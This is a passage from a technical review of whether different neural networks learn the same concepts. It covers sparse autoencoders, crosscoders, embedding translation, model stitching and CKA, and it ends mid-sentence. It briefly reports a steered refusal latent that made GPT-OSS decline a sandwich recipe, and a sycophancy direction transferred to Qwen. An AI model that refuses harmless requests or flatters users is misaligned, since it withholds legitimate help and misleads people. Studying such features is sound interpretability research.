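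Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in new passages. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

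A random network can produce such latents because it still receives the same input each time a given word appears. Each word is rare, so the input is already sparse, and much of this structure survives multiplication by random weights. The SAE can then assign a latent to the word. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, didn't become more abstract in later layers.

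Two untrained networks could each have a latent labelled "the word *dog*". Matching by label would count this as a shared concept, although neither network has learned anything about dogs and the agreement comes from the text and the tokenizer. A label for a broader theme is better evidence, but it also calls for caution. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts frozen at or near random values, and these scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. A good label shows that a latent fires in a describable pattern, but not that the model uses that pattern or that another training run would find it.

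Matching by activations may have the same weakness, since two latents that fire only on "dog" will correlate closely whichever networks they come from. Neither Lan's group nor Wang's reported the natural baseline, which is how well latents match between two separately randomised networks. That baseline might be low. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, hardly any latents were stable, even though many still had labels that scored well. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring label that training produced a feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a 2026 study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched latents also pass a test of their effect on the network's output.

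### Reading overlap between models against overlap between seeds

The overlap between two models' SAE dictionaries is hard to interpret without knowing how well two dictionaries for the same model would match. Suppose two models have the same 1,000 features, and each SAE finds a random 600 of them. A latent in one dictionary then has a 60% chance of a counterpart in another, whether the second dictionary describes the same model or the other one. Someone who looked only at the overlap between models might conclude that 40% of their features differ, when none do. If the models shared only 500 features, two dictionaries for the same model would still overlap by 60%, but dictionaries for different models would overlap by 30%. Dividing 30% by 60% gives 50%, the true proportion of shared features.

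This correction assumes that SAEs find shared and unshared features equally often, which is doubtful. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which are probably also the features that different models are most likely to share.

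Suppose again that two models share 500 of their 1,000 features, but that an SAE finds 90% of the shared features and 30% of the others. The overlap is then 75% between seeds and 67.5% between models. The second figure is 90% of the first, although the models share only half their features. Wang's scores of 0.74 and 0.81 are correlations, not shares of latents, but they could overstate similarity in the same way. They show that Pythia and Mamba agree almost as well as two SAEs for Pythia do on the features that these SAEs can find.

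The gap can also be much wider than it was for Pythia and Mamba. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median best correlation of 0.44 between dictionaries trained separately on four language models. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached 0.77, though this is only one pair. Randomness in SAE training therefore seems to account for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. The rest may reflect real differences between the models, or differences in how well each SAE captured its model. Matching latents after training can't separate these two causes, which is one reason *SharedSAE* trains a single dictionary on all four models.

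## One dictionary trained on several models

Training a single dictionary on all the models at once gives each latent the same index in every model, so the latents don't need to be matched afterwards. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard version, called a crosscoder. However, joint training can create some of the agreement between models that the method is supposed to measure.

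### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder reads the vectors that models A and B compute for the same piece of text. It has one list of latents, but each latent has a separate encoder vector w and decoder vector d for each model. The strength of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · xᴬ + wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

This is a single number to which both models contribute. Each model's decoder then uses the same strengths to rebuild that model's vector:

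xᴬ ≈ bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + … + fₙdₙᴬ

xᴮ ≈ bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + … + fₙdₙᴮ

Training lowers a joint loss:

loss = (squared error for A) + (squared error for B) + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

In the SAE described earlier, every decoder direction had length 1. Here the lengths can vary, so they indicate how much each model's reconstruction relies on a latent. The usual test is the relative decoder norm, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). A latent with a value near 0.5 counts as shared, and one with a value near 0 or 1 counts as exclusive to one model. The two decoder vectors can point in any direction, so the method works for models of different widths, but "the same feature" is defined only by when the latent fires.

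Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, the text predictor that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further) to make the assistant. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and most of the rest shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, while nearly all the shared ones had closely aligned decoder vectors. This is weak evidence for universality because one model was a modified copy of the other.

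The three groups also depend on how the penalty combines the two decoder vectors. It adds their lengths, so if a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in model A, giving it an equally long one in model B doubles the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, it would rise by only 41%. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that this version produces no exclusive latents. The same two models can therefore appear to differ by thousands of features or by none, depending on the formula.

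### Why different features can merge into one shared latent

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training favors the shared ones, and an exclusive latent has to cover several features to provide as much benefit. In synthetic data with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, both kinds fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often.

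The same competition can make two different features look like one. Suppose model A has a feature for songbirds and model B has one for garden birds. In a short text, each fires at strength 1 on ten tokens, eight of which are the same. Both models also have a feature for French, which fires on ten other tokens. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring small adjustments to the strengths, the options are:

| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
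|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds (A only), garden birds (B only) | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| French (shared), songbirds (A only) | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| French (shared), one merged bird latent | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| French, songbirds and garden birds, all separate | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The merged latent adds half of A's feature to half of B's. It fires at strength 1 on the eight shared tokens and 0.5 on the other four, where it reconstructs both models with a small error. If the dictionary has room for three latents, keeping the features separate gives the lowest loss. If it has room for only two, merging gives a much lower loss than the alternatives. With these numbers, merging beats the next best option even when the two features share only two of their ten tokens.

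The merged latent has equally long decoder vectors in both models, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 0.5. Anyone reading the examples that activate it most strongly would label it "birds" and count it as a shared concept. But the concept's boundary differs between the two models, so a crosscoder with too few latents could hide exceptions to Wentworth's prediction.

To make the exclusive latents clearer, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared and reduced the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. The shared latents captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. This change does not help detect merged features, because a merged latent would still count as shared.

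### Shared concepts that look exclusive

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained one on the small open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. 3,176 latents seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model. The researchers traced the error to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

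They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model. If λ is 0.1, reconstructing it in the base model would reduce the squared error by 0.0016 but add 0.004 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the base decoder vector to zero. The concept is still in the base model, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

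The other cause is latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 units of penalty. Two exclusive latents that fire on the same tokens, one for each model, add 1 + 1 = 2 units and rebuild the vectors equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with decoder vectors pointing in the same direction.

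To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of each supposedly exclusive latent that best fitted the base model's vectors, then divided it by the same figure for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting the unreconstructed part of the vectors separately reveals shrinkage, and fitting the reconstructed part reveals decoupling. The test fits the chat model's direction to the base model's vectors, so it assumes that both models use the same coordinates and would need changes to work on models from different families.

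To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and sets the others to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes weak decoder vectors to zero. BatchTopK also discourages using two latents where one would do, because each takes up one of the limited places. With this change, most of the apparently exclusive latents passed both tests.

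They also tested whether the exclusive latents affect behaviour. They added some of these latents to the base model's vectors, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between its predictions and the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the relative norm did not identify the latents that most reduced the gap.

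BatchTopK makes the label "exclusive" more reliable, but it may not do the same for "shared". A merged bird latent takes up one place among the latents BatchTopK keeps active, where two separate latents would often take up two. BatchTopK also ranks latents by their strength multiplied by the sum of both decoder lengths, which favours latents used for both models.

### Reserving latents for each model

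*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply crosscoders to models from different families. Researchers had previously used them only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. To counter the bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary in advance. In their main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents are reserved for model A, 5% are reserved for model B, and the remaining 90% are shared.

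They first tested this design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 existed in only one of two simulated models. Model B's version of each shared concept was model A's version after a random linear transformation and shift. They compared the divided crosscoder with a standard one and with the remedy of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. All three learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. The divided crosscoder had the shortest delay and recovered the most exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. But it usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved section or latents that matched no concept.

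Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this drawback because they want to find dangerous differences between models, and a false alarm does less harm than a missed problem. For the question of natural concepts, however, the number of exclusive latents is not evidence of how much two models differ, because the researchers fix the size of the reserved sections beforehand and training tends to fill them however similar the models are.

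They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Among the latents reserved for Qwen, one controlled agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When they added the latent's direction to Qwen's internal vectors, a technique called steering, it answered with propaganda. When they subtracted the direction, it answered more truthfully. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending. Among the latents reserved for Llama, they found one for American exceptionalism. Steering with it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

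As a check, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to transfer each latent's direction to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. All these political latents received the highest score for difference. The main Communist Party latent appeared in training runs with all three random seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared with only two.

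Qwen has a direction for the Chinese Communist Party's positions that has no linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still have the concept and represent it in another way. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that "exclusive" describes a representation, not what a model understands.

These examples also can't show that models differ mainly about politics, because the researchers used an automatic filter to look for potentially harmful features and expected ideological ones from earlier work. They report that most of the latents in the reserved sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found another Communist Party latent, but the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent case. They also unexpectedly found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright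 grounds. With enough steering on this latent, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The shared latents passed a test that did not depend on the crosscoder's own scores. Using a separate method, the researchers found a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic (it flatters and agrees with the user). No latent closely matched this direction; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. They took the ten shared latents closest to it and averaged their Qwen decoder vectors, weighting each by its latent's closeness to the Llama direction. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way.

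This success is good evidence that the ten latents correspond across the two models in a way that affects behaviour. If they had combined unrelated features of the two models, their average in Qwen should have had no particular connection with sycophancy. However, sycophancy is a broad trait, and an average of ten latents could work even if each latent covered somewhat different cases in the two models.

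### A dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* trains one dictionary on four models from different developers, each with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Because the models split text into different tokens, the method divides each passage into short stretches that begin and end at the same places for all four, and uses each model's vector at the last token of each stretch. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, and 128 are active at a time.

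Each model computes its own strength for every latent, unlike in a crosscoder, so the strengths can be compared across models. Half the time, training uses joint selection, which scales each model's strengths to the same overall size, adds them up and keeps the top 128 latents for all four models. The other half, it uses solo selection, in which one randomly chosen model's strengths determine which latents are kept for all four. The loss also includes a cross-reconstruction term, which penalizes errors in rebuilding each model's vectors from the other models' strengths.

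With each model selecting alone, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' vectors. Separate SAEs of the same size explained 83.1%, so sharing a dictionary preserved 96.6% of what they achieved. The researchers then correlated the strengths of the same latent in different models and compared the results with SPARC, an earlier method for training shared dictionaries:

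| Dictionary | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, solo selection |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.43 |

SPARC ranks first when latents are selected jointly for all the models and last when they are selected separately for each. Joint selection raises the correlation because it makes each latent active on the same tokens in every model. Suppose a latent is selected on 1% of tokens, and its strengths on those tokens are unrelated between two models, with a standard deviation of half their mean. The correlation over all tokens is still about 0.80, because both models have zeros in the same places. Scores under joint selection, including SharedSAE's 0.90, are therefore poor evidence of agreement. The 0.79 is much better evidence, because it comes from selecting each model's latents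 independently.

SPARC's zero exaggerates its failure, though, because it did find a core of latents that the models share, along with a large number that they don't. When each model selected latents on its own, the four models still agreed on an average of 49 of the 128 latents for each token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's latents, while OLMo-2 used 31,097. For pairs that included Gemma, the median correlation over the latents that both models used was 0.74 to 0.77. For the other pairs it was 0.00, because those medians covered many thousands of latents that rarely fire.

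SharedSAE produced far fewer exclusive latents than the 10% of the dictionary that Jiralerspong and Bricken's divided crosscoder reserves for them. In a probe without any selection step, the researchers could confirm only 24 latents that respond in a single model, or 0.07% of the dictionary. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large is probably due more to how the dictionaries were designed.

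### Whether the models already shared these concepts

These results show that researchers can train one dictionary that describes several models well. They do not by themselves show that the models had the same concepts before the dictionary was trained. *SharedSAE* claims only that one dictionary describes its four models well, though it also calls the agreement "a property of the models, not of the shared training text".

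In a smaller run, the researchers removed the cross-reconstruction term from the loss. The median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a latent's 50 strongest examples that coincided across models fell from 20 to 10. But the dictionary described each model almost as well, explaining 94.3% as much variance as separate SAEs instead of 94.5%. Two dictionaries can fit the same models almost equally well but give different estimates of how much the models have in common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show which dictionary is closer to the concepts the models use.

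Different dictionaries can fit a model about equally well, so joint training can pick latents that work for every model. Joint training therefore shows that a common description exists, but not that it is the only good one, or that training a dictionary on any single model would produce it.

Adding new models gives stronger evidence. The researchers froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and decoder for each one. For Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention with a different mechanism, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own SAE. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which Tencent released after the dictionary was finished, the figure was 101%. Neither model influenced the list of latents, so both must contain the information needed to tell when these latents should fire, in a form that a simple encoder can read. But a model can contain such information without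 treating it as a single concept.

The latents also seem to have similar meanings in the four original models. The researchers labelled 90 of them for each model without seeing the other models' labels, and for 88 of them all four labels named the same concept. They had chosen most of the candidates partly for their high correlation between models, so this rate would probably be lower for typical latents. Twenty-four of the 90 concerned individual words, 51 concerned phrases or syntax, and only 15 concerned abstract topics or types of discourse. Most of the 90 latents therefore represent regularities of language, which makes them weak candidates for natural concepts.

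The latents' effects on the models' output match less well. For each of 280 latents, the researchers compared the 30 tokens it made more likely in each model. The median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This measure misses translations, so it understates the similarity. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. Still, a latent that fires on the same text in two models can play a partly different role in each.

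### Controls that were run and controls that are missing

*SharedSAE* reports several controls. Shuffling the latents 100 times among others that fire about equally often reduced the correlation to about zero and the number of latents that all four models selected to about 3 of 128. Matching the individual entries of the models' vectors, without a dictionary, gave a correlation of only 0.14. In synthetic data with 512 planted concepts, the shared dictionary recovered as many as separate SAEs did, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing.

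They also tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train it, and the solo correlation was still 0.72. They therefore say that the agreement doesn't come from shared text. But the test rules out only the dictionary's training text as the source. The four language models had learned from large collections of web text that must overlap considerably, and testing the dictionary on new text can't remove that shared cause.

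The shuffles break up the latents after training, so they can't measure how much agreement the training itself creates. Measuring that would require repeating the whole procedure on inputs that should produce no agreement, such as vectors from one model paired with another model's vectors for unrelated passages. Any latents that still had equal decoder norms would be products of the method.

Crosscoder latents may count as shared even when the paired inputs differ in meaning. *ChronoLens* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026), a study of historical language change, trained crosscoders on parliamentary speeches in five languages, using groups of sentences matched in length but not in meaning. Some latents still counted as shared under a test based on decoder norms. These latents may reflect real common structure within the single multilingual model that encoded all the sentences, but the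 sentences did not need the same content for a latent to pass. *ChronoLens* also trained a control crosscoder with the languages mixed at random, and required the real one to have at least twice as many language-specific latents. This control guards against false differences, but comparisons between models need an equivalent control for false similarity.

Untrained networks would provide another control. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs learn latents for individual words even in networks with random weights, so a dictionary trained jointly on four random networks should find some shared latents. Such single-word latents probably can't explain most of SharedSAE's result, since fewer than 2% of its latents respond mainly to a single token. But random networks also preserve some information about neighbouring words, and measuring how much correlation that produces would require an experiment.

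The most useful missing test for natural concepts would use concepts that almost match across models. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data, each concept was either in both models or in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came closer by varying how often a feature fired in both simulated models at the same time. Features that rarely fired in both at once were learned as separate latents, each exclusive to one model, even though both models had them. Nobody has reported how much two concepts with different boundaries must overlap before a crosscoder merges them. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a shared latent represents one concept or two similar ones.

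## Whether one model can use what another has learned

The previous comparisons mostly measured how alike two models are. A more practical test is to convert a vector from one model and see whether it still works in another. The conversion needs a learned map, so what success means depends on the information used to fit that map.

### Translating embeddings without matched pairs

A text-embedding model converts a passage into a single vector, its embedding, and gives passages with similar meanings similar vectors. A map between two models' embeddings is easy to fit when both models have embedded the same passages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fitted one without any such pairs. Their method, vec2vec, used a million embeddings from each model, computed from two sets of passages with no overlap. Both sets came from Natural Questions,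 a collection of user queries and answers from Wikipedia.

vec2vec has a small network for each model that carries its embeddings into a shared space, and another that carries vectors from the shared space back out. To translate from model 1 to model 2, one goes in through model 1's network and out through model 2's. Call this translation F₁, and the reverse F₂. Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial loss:** extra networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them fail. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space.
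- **Reconstruction loss:** an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss:** an embedding x that goes to the other model's space and back should also return unchanged, so training lowers ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- **Vector-space preservation:** the inner products between translated embeddings should be consistent with those in the target space.

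Under the first three losses, a translator could still swap passages about football with passages about cooking, because the resulting set of vectors would be realistic and swapping twice would restore the originals. But if football is close to cricket in both models and cooking is not, the swap changes the inner products, which the fourth loss penalizes. When Jha and colleagues removed the fourth loss for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero. Removing the cycle-consistency loss had the same effect.

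To measure accuracy, they translated the embeddings of 8,192 new passages and checked whether the closest real embedding in the target model belonged to the same passage. They used five text models built on three older networks, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The three models built on BERT need no translation, because their raw vectors already find the right match at least 99% of the time. The informative results are the 14 translations between models with different foundations, and those to and from CLIP:

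| Test | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first result is very strong, since chance is about 0.01% with 8,192 candidates. The results for medical records are much weaker. For translations between models with different foundations, one of a patient's conditions was among the ten closest disease names in only 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when the same model encoded both the record and the disease names. Jha and colleagues nevertheless cite the translation of terms such as "alveolar periostitis", which never appears in the training passages, as evidence of a universal representation.

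Training was also unreliable. For two models with different foundations, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for two related models. The researchers kept the best of several runs. If they chose it by accuracy, they used some information about the true pairs.

### A rotation is nearly enough

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got better results with a simpler method that has no discriminators:

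1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale the vectors to length 1.
2. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and compute how similar the cluster centres are to one another.
3. Match the two sets of clusters so that their tables of similarities agree as closely as possible.
4. Repeat this 30 times, since a single matching is often wrong, and describe every passage by its similarity to all the matched centres.
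5. For each passage in model A, find the 50 passages in model B with the most similar descriptions. Their average embedding serves as a substitute for the missing partner.
6. Fit the rotation that best carries A's embeddings onto these substitutes, then use it to find better substitutes and fit again.

This method matched 96–100% of passages in all 20 directions between the five text models, with about 26,000 training passages per model. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. The method was also much more stable than vec2vec, although one pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20.

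The final map averages several rotations, so it is close to a rotation itself, and rotations preserve distances. But its success doesn't show that the models have nearly the same distances between passages, because the translations are only approximate. The average cosine between a translated embedding and its true counterpart was only 0.49 to 0.71, and a cosine of 0.55 is an angle of about 57 degrees. That is enough to find the right passage because two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a rough translation can still be much closer to the right passage than to any wrong one. The margin is smaller for real embeddings, which spread less evenly.

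The cosines reported for vec2vec are higher, at 0.74 to 0.92, but they are misleading because all the embeddings from one model share a large common component, which Dar subtracts. When Jha and colleagues translated from Granite to GTE, the cosine was 0.87, but a baseline that matched almost no passages correctly scored 0.85. The embedding results therefore fit the earlier finding that models agree more on which items are close than on exactly how close they are.

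### Why success without pairs is stronger evidence

A map fitted on pairs of vectors from two models can match those pairs well even when the models' representations have little in common. In 768 dimensions, a linear map can fit 768 pairs of random vectors perfectly. Such a map will fail when tested on new passages, but success on that test shows only that one model's vectors can be predicted from the other's. The fitted map may magnify a direction that one model barely uses and the other relies on heavily.

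Without paired examples, a method can use only the shape of each set of vectors. Suppose two models each represent three topics, and the distances between the topics are 1, 2 and 2.5 in both. The two triangles line up in only one way, so we can match the topics without labels. If all the distances were 2, six matchings would fit equally well. Success therefore requires the models to share an arrangement irregular enough to have only one good match, so the map between the models is unlikely to have created the agreement.

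Jha and colleagues' results don't rule out other shared causes. Both sets of passages came from one collection, so if that collection has many passages about films and few about chemistry, both models' embeddings will be dense in the region for films. The tests on tweets and medical records used translators trained on Natural Questions on both sides. The models were also trained for the same task, placing passages with similar meanings together, on text that people wrote. Jha and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. Their results are good evidence that such networks find the same large-scale arrangement of topics in written text, but that arrangement could reflect what people write about as much as how the world is divided.

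In a small experiment that went beyond text, Jha and colleagues used a translator from Granite to CLIP, trained only on text, to search for pictures by their captions. The search placed the right picture among the first 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 0.3% by chance and 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings. The link between words and pictures came from CLIP, which had learned from both, but Granite's arrangement of captions was similar enough to CLIP's for the translator to use that link.

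### Stitching one network to another

Stitching requires more of the second model, which has to continue the computation from the vector it receives. As in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, a layer T joins the early layers f of one network (the sender) to the later layers g of another (the receiver), so the combined network computes g(T(f(x))) for an input x. Training changes only T, which is usually an affine map (it multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds an offset).

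There are two main ways to fit T. Task-loss matching adjusts it until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching adjusts it until T(f(x)) is as close as possible to the vector the receiver would compute for x at that point. Only direct matching checks whether T produces vectors like the receiver's own.

*Model Stitching* (2023) reported an early sign of trouble. The researchers expected each layer to be interchangeable only with layers at a similar depth, but late layers could feed much earlier ones with high accuracy, while stitching in the other direction did not work well. They suggested that networks might preserve nearly all the detail of an image up to their late layers. They also considered a technical reason, which is that enlarging a late layer's small grid of values to fit an early layer loses no information, while shrinking an early layer's grid loses some.

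Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a more worrying explanation. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers to classify small photographs, then stitched layers within each network. By any sensible measure, a layer should be most similar to itself. Task-loss matching gave this result for only 64% of layers in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers, while direct matching gave it for every layer.

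They suspected that T was producing vectors that the receiver never computes for real photographs but that happen to lead to the right answer. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal vectors from unusual ones. In most cases the detector could separate the stitched vectors from the normal ones almost perfectly, even when the combined network was highly accurate. This sometimes happened when a layer fed into itself. In that case T started out changing nothing, which was already a perfect solution, and training moved T away from it.

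### Stitching colours and noise into a digit classifier

A stitch can also succeed when the sender has none of the information that the receiver normally uses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this with image classifiers in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. In one experiment, the receiver had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits, while the sender had learned to recognise ten colours from plain patches that contained no shapes. The researchers matched each colour to a digit, then trained and tested the stitch on the patches. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the receiver on real digits.

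They then replaced the sender with random vectors, one for each digit, and added noise to make thousands of copies of each. This also worked. Similar noise worked in a network trained on ordinary photographs too, except in the earliest layers. In another test, a photograph classifier fed a network that recognises bird songs, and the combination reached 88% when the two were joined at the last layer. The bird-song network had scored 78% on its own task.

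Smith and colleagues think these stitches work largely because the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters. Suppose a sender represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), and a receiver outputs "0" for the vector (5, 2) and "1" for (−1, 3). The matrix with columns (5, 2) and (−1, 3) maps red to the first of these vectors and green to the second, so the receiver outputs "0" for red and "1" for green. A linear map can do this for any set of clusters whose centres are linearly independent, whatever the clusters mean. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy fell when the researchers added enough noise to blur the clusters. They could also stitch a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8.

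This weakens the evidence from the earliest stitching results, because Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted their layer on correct labels. It may matter less for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens. That is usually more than the number of dimensions in their vectors, so a linear map has less freedom to assign every outcome separately.

### Repairs

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which ignores the labels and mostly produces vectors of the kind the receiver normally computes. But it can mislead if the inputs contain two clues to the same answer. Suppose every photograph of a cat has a pixel of a certain colour. A sender that detects only the pixel can predict the receiver's vector for "cat" fairly well, even though the receiver detects the animal.

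In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) separate the two clues by training the stitch on images made from random noise. They adjust the noise until the sender represents it almost as it represents a real photograph, then train the stitch to match whatever the receiver computes for the adjusted image. If both networks rely on the same properties, the receiver also responds to the image much as it does to the photograph. If the sender relies only on the pixel, the image may contain the pixel but no cat, and the receiver's response to it is useless as a target. The stitch then fails when tested on real photographs.

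With ordinary training images, all four fitting methods, including direct matching, gave high similarity in the late layers, even for a sender that relied on coloured pixels. With the adjusted images, the similarity measured by the three methods that use the receiver's responses quickly fell to chance for that sender. It fell less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random seed.

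The same test showed that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors) were more similar to each other than ordinary networks were. Two ordinary networks can therefore agree on real photographs but differ in what they ignore, so the boundaries of their concepts may differ too. All these studies used image classifiers. The test would be hard to repeat on language models because it adjusts the pixels of an image gradually, which can't be done with words.

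*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) offers a different repair, which tests one piece of information at a time and in both directions between two networks. The method learns a rotation for each network that places the information behind some behaviour in a fixed set of coordinates. It then replaces those coordinates in one network with the other's and checks whether the behaviour changes as it should. In one task, a network reads a number of tokens and must then produce the same number of responses. If a network that has read two tokens receives the coordinates from one that has read five, it should produce five responses.

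A misleading success is less likely here than in ordinary stitching, because the rest of the receiver's vector is unchanged and the transfer must work in both directions. Grant found that small recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task they learned. Number is one of the best candidates for a natural concept, so this is some evidence that networks can share a concept but represent it differently.

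### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) is the most direct study of whether shared representations lead to shared computation in large language models. It compared 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems split equally among school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. Most of the results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, using each model's vector for the last token of the problem.

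Usama and Chang first looked at where in the network the models have similar representations. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They defined the decision stage as the first layer at which the probe beat chance. The average CKA was 0.875 before that stage and 0.274 after it, and the drop was larger than 0.40 for 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They conclude that models encode a problem similarly but use different computations to answer it.

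Vector width doesn't explain this drop, since each model's vectors have the same width before and after the decision. But the chance level of CKA can vary between layers, so part of the 0.875 may be chance. A more ordinary possible cause of the drop is that the models begin their replies differently. In the last layers, the vector for the final token largely determines the first word of the reply. If one model tends to begin with "The" and another with the answer itself, their vectors may differ even if they solved the problem in the same way. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

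### Are models more alike on problems they fail?

Usama and Chang then grouped the problems by difficulty. The 201 hard problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, had an average CKA of 0.897. The 224 easy ones, which at least ten models solved, had an average of 0.830. The two largest models showed a similar gap. By subject, CKA was higher for hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but only by 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics, it was higher for easy problems, at 0.89 compared with 0.76 for hard ones.

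These groups are small, and the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the width artefact could be large. If two models' vectors were unrelated and spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, their CKA would be 0.91 on 201 problems and 0.90 on 224, both higher than the actual scores. Real vectors spread less evenly, so their chance level is lower, but Usama and Chang don't report it. A CKA near 0.9 on 200 problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of strong agreement.

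The gap between hard and easy problems is more robust. Under the approximation used earlier for width, the shortfall from a perfect score is

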